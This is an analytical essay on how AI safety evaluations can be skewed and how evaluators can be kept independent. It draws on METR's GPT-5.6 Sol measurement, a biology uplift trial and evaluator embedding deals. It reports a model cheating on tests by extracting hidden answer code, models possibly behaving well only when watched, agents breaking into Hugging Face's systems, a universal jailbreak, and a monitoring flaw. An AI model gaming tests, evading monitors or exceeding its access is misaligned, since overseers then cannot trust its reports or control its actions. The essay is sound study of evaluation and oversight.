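| Dangers tested | Company and government, by agreement | Leave out the danger most likely to delay release |
| Elicitation effort | Evaluator, within the company's limits on time and access | Stop trying early |
| Scoring rule | Evaluator | Count doubtful successes as failures |
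| Danger threshold | Company | Set it just above the model's score |
| Confidence wording | Evaluator, sometimes after the company's review | Write "no evidence that it can" instead of "we could not rule it out" |
| Release of findings | Company under contract, or government | Publish only the reassuring results |

Someone who wanted to exaggerate a danger could use the same choices in the other direction.

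### METR's three figures

METR, a nonprofit research group that tests AI systems, encountered the scoring problem in June 2026 when it estimated the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the time a person would need for tasks that the AI system has a 50% chance of completing, not how long the system can keep running.

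The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR then had to decide what to do with such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
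|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

How an evaluator counts cheating can greatly change the result. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a group of long tasks, solves 40 honestly, cheats on 30 and fails 30. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 57 percent if the evaluator discards those attempts, and 70 percent if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which success falls to half, so these tasks are longer than the model's time horizon under the first rule and shorter under the other two. Discarding attempts also removes evidence. METR lost all its data on several of the most informative long tasks, and the resulting interval for the time horizon extends to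 more than five years of full-time work.

Each treatment has a reasonable argument behind it. A model that finds the answer key has not shown that it can do the work, but someone worried about AI systems evading their controls may care a lot that it found the key. METR also thinks a test's instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the scoring problem depends partly on how the evaluator wrote them.

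Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the low figure, 11.3 hours, puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, while the high figure, 270 hours, is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. A government eager for the model's release could accurately quote the low figure, and one that wanted to restrict it could just as accurately quote the high one.

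METR did neither. Its standard practice was already to count cheating as failure, and it published all three estimates and said that none was a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models in software and research tasks. It based that conclusion partly on the long-term trend in AI abilities and partly on other test scores that OpenAI, the model's developer, had given it.

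### The biology trial

A larger experiment was almost as open to interpretation. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work resembling the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading AI models without the usual safety filters, and 76 to use the internet alone.

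The main outcome was completing three central tasks. Four of the AI users did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of those without AI (6.6 percent). The difference was far too small to support a conclusion, and two more successes among the AI users would have put them ahead. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without. With so few successes, their trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

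After seeing how few people had succeeded, the researchers combined results from all five of the trial's tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, a range that includes no effect (a ratio of 1). AI users also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps recorded.

The result also depended on which participants the researchers counted. Among all participants, 69 percent of AI users succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80 and 63 percent, and the difference met that standard.

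From the same trial, one newspaper could honestly report that AI gave beginners no significant help in making a virus, and another that it probably made them 40 percent more likely to succeed at a laboratory task. Readers could be misled if they took the first report to mean that AI had no effect, or if they missed how wide the uncertainty interval around the 40 percent estimate was. The trial is better evidence against a very large effect, at least for the models of mid-2025. Newer models may help more, and the researchers warn against treating their result as a worst case.

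Neither this trial nor METR's measurement is a case of politicization. The biologists registered their main outcome before the work began. They later lowered the threshold for success in one task to a fifth of its original level, but before anyone analyzing the results knew which participants had used AI, so they could not have chosen the new threshold to favor one answer. Two funders, one of them an AI industry body, had seats on the advisory board that authorized publication, but nothing suggests that they used those seats to influence the findings.

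### Why a bent result is hard to catch

Later events exposed some of the errors in the estimates on Vietnam and Iraq. A verdict on an AI system may never be tested this way, because the feared event may have no precedent and may never happen. Jackson and colleagues explain that engineers who estimate the risk of a reactor accident can list most of the ways the reactor might fail, but nobody can do this for a general-purpose AI system. And if a company adds safeguards because of a warning and no disaster follows, outsiders cannot tell whether the safeguards worked or were never needed. An evaluator who doesn't expect the verdict to be tested has less to lose by giving the answer others want to hear.

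Test results may also reveal little about how a model behaves elsewhere, as the researcher Alex Mallen told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). One reason is that a model may recognize the test. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment, and a model that does this could behave well only while it thinks someone is watching.

METR found the model's open misbehavior reassuring in one respect, because OpenAI had caught and reported it. METR would worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, in case it had learned to hide its misbehavior. This reasoning is sensible, but it lets an evaluator treat almost any result as either reassuring or alarming. Team B's 1976 reading of Soviet caution had a similar weakness. METR at least says that deep access to the company's internal systems would help settle which interpretation is right.

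The company decides whether to grant such access. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a "universal jailbreak", a method of getting past the safeguards on an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem before release. It may well have, but the institute could not properly test the final version, so the public had only the company's word.

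Few people are qualified to challenge a company's account. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes a handful of small groups, most of them nonprofits. Kalkar and colleagues say the pool of qualified evaluators overlaps heavily with the companies' own staff, and that the two groups share social circles and ideas about risk. Government draws on the same people, as Burns's brief appointment at CAISI showed. An evaluator who may want a job at a laboratory has some reason not to offend it, though someone who knows a laboratory from the inside may also be harder to fool.

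Employees who talk to evaluators may also worry about their jobs. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. He has an interest in the dispute, but employees who can't tell which conversations are safe may avoid all of them, as intelligence analysts may when a colleague is dismissed without explanation.

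Secrecy makes it harder to repeat a test. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports on 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with the American center. Scale keeps the test data private, which protects the test but prevents most outsiders from judging whether the questions measure a real danger.

### What the oversell model predicts

Nobody has tested Rovner's oversell model on AI evaluators, so it supports only a conditional prediction. Suppose a government has promised to win an AI race, a group strong enough to defeat that policy wants slower development, and the government's evaluators find a leading domestic AI system too dangerous to release. Under Rovner's model, leaders would press the evaluators to change or soften the finding, most bluntly when a vote or a release was near.

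Parts of this already describe the United States. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites the view of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies will slow down. But Kalkar and colleagues cite a 2026 poll in which 86 percent of Americans favored mandatory independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development. The poll does not show that anyone would change a vote over the issue. However, a bipartisan bill introduced in July would require outside assessments of the largest developers every six months, so opponents of a fast race have at least one way to defeat the policy. No public evidence shows that the government's evaluators have reached a finding of the kind the prediction requires.

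Leaders would also pressure evaluators only if the public took the evaluators' opinion seriously. Intelligence agencies have that authority, but a small testing center that has been renamed twice probably does not. A government has little reason to demand different findings when it can ignore such an office or keep its findings secret. By this logic, pressure would grow if reformers made the center well known and able to publish.

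A government that had publicly restricted a model could instead press its evaluators for findings that made the model look dangerous. The prediction would fail if a government facing all the conditions let its evaluators publish an unwelcome finding unchanged. The theory would look weaker if leaders pressed hard even when they faced no domestic opposition.

### Checks that intelligence analysts lacked

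AI evaluators have some advantages over the analysts of 1967, who could not count the Vietnamese militia again. An evaluator can repeat a test on the same model, and several institutes can test that model separately. If a government distorted its own finding, an ally's institute might contradict it.

Outsiders can also test a model once a company has released it. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that the two rivals published tests of each other's public models in August 2025. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's models were at least as well aligned with their developers' intentions as its own models were. A company is more believable when it reports such a finding about a competitor than when it reports it about itself.

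Outside testing after release may come too late if a model is dangerous, and it misses models that companies use only internally. A finding about one version may not hold for the next. Independent researchers may also fear legal trouble for probing a product without permission, so *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended legal protection for outside evaluators.

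Leaders have a personal stake in knowing whether their AI systems will obey, because a president who puts an unreliable system into the armed forces could suffer directly when it disobeys. This is a good reason to expect less pressure on tests for loss of control than on tests for harm to other people, such as fraud or biased decisions, but it is no guarantee. Generals have always needed accurate counts of the enemy, and that need has not always protected the counts from pressure. In Prendergast's model, a boss who sincerely wants the truth can still reward agreement.

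### Remedies and the choices they protect

| Remedy | What it protects | Tried on AI systems? |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds and scoring fixed beforehand | Scoring rule and danger threshold | Partly, as in the biology trial |
| "Insufficient evidence" as a permitted finding | Confidence wording | In effect, by METR in June 2026 |
| Editorial control for evaluators | Wording and release | Partly; companies keep some rights |
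| Embedded evaluators | Elicitation and access | Two short pilots; longer work agreed in November 2026 |
| Pooled funding | Choice of evaluator and scope | No |
| Power to stop a release | Use of the finding | Not by outside evaluators |
| Separate budget and management | All six choices, against the evaluator's own superiors | No |

**Fixing the rules first.** Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to record their question, methods and required evidence before testing, and to justify any later change. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this kind of rule to the one stock exchanges use to halt trading at a preset level, so that nobody has to decide in a panic. Evaluators cannot foresee everything. METR had a rule for cheating and still got a number it did not trust, and the biologists had to move a threshold. The record of changes is as useful as the plan because readers can see when someone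 made each change and why.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that auditors should be able to define their own measures and criteria instead of only checking the company's. Otherwise a company could keep to its danger threshold for one model and raise it before the next.

Kalkar and colleagues would let an evaluator report that the evidence was insufficient. An evaluator who must choose between "safe" and "dangerous" may give a poorly documented model the benefit of the doubt, which rewards the company for withholding documents. The third option works only if someone has decided what happens after a finding of insufficient evidence. At Sandia, neither side could prove its case about the older bombs, and they stayed in service. If a company may release a model after such a finding, it still benefits from withholding documents.

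**Editorial control.** METR had to let OpenAI's communications and legal staff approve its June report, and it published an earlier report on an OpenAI model under the same condition. METR says that OpenAI checked only for confidential information and that the review changed no conclusions. But it also told readers that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on private information, and that they should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. These disclosures are useful, but readers cannot tell from them what a more timid evaluator would have left out.

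Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in September 2026 that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI soon agreed. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said both companies were still seeking strict control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew could decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it redacted only confidential information and did not want approval over full reports.

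Companies have trade secrets to protect, so evaluators cannot reasonably demand to publish everything. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving companies a narrow right to redact sensitive material and having the evaluator state whether the redactions affect the conclusions. Such a statement would have helped readers of the Iraq white paper, who could not tell which agencies had dissented.

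Embedded evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. In March 2026 one METR researcher spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its internal AI agents, and found that changing a single setting could make the monitoring system misclassify the agents' activity. Someone testing the model from outside would have been very unlikely to notice this. That summer METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI after its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but they could not question the model involved.

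On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators. One of them, Apollo Research, will place six people at OpenAI for four months. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but argues that they get less access than OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Apollo's publication terms are fairly strong, because OpenAI may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable. But Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

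Embedding raises the dispute between Kent and Kendall again, because evaluators who share an office with the developers will learn more but may also start to think like them. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor, mainly to protect trade secrets. American law makes some senior bank examiners wait one year before taking paid work at a bank they supervised. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for moves in both directions. But with so few evaluators, long waits could leave some of the work undone.

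According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will directly pay its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators has objected to such ties in an open letter. Accenture may do honest work, but it could lose more than the evaluation contract if it displeases Anthropic. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and could take their business elsewhere if they disliked a rating.

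Kalkar and colleagues propose that AI companies pay a compulsory fee into a fund whose administrator picks the evaluator. Drug companies' fees already help pay for the US government's review of new medicines. No such fund exists for AI. Illinois will require yearly outside audits of the largest developers from 2028, but the developers will still hire the auditors. A pooled fund would protect evaluators from companies better than from politicians, because a government that appointed the administrator could pass over evaluators whose findings it disliked. The administrator would therefore need protection from political pressure.

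**Power to stop a release.** Outside evaluators can warn a company or publish their concerns, but they cannot stop a release. Companies have paused their own work, so stopping is possible, but the decision rests with the party that loses by stopping. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that an untested power to stop is "a claim, not a fact". Naval Reactors has the power to stop work and a good record. But if an evaluator had this power, each finding could do far more harm to a company or a government, which would give them more reason to bend it. Without protected funding and a secure term of office, the power could leave the evaluator worse off.

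Giving AI testing offices their own budgets and management would help most against pressure from inside government, where pooled funding helps least. The Columbia investigators urged NASA to create a technical authority with its own funding. Neither the American nor the British AI testing office has comparable independence, since both belong to departments whose ministers also promote the AI industry. A separate budget would not secure access, which the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board still lacked in 2026 despite having its own budget.
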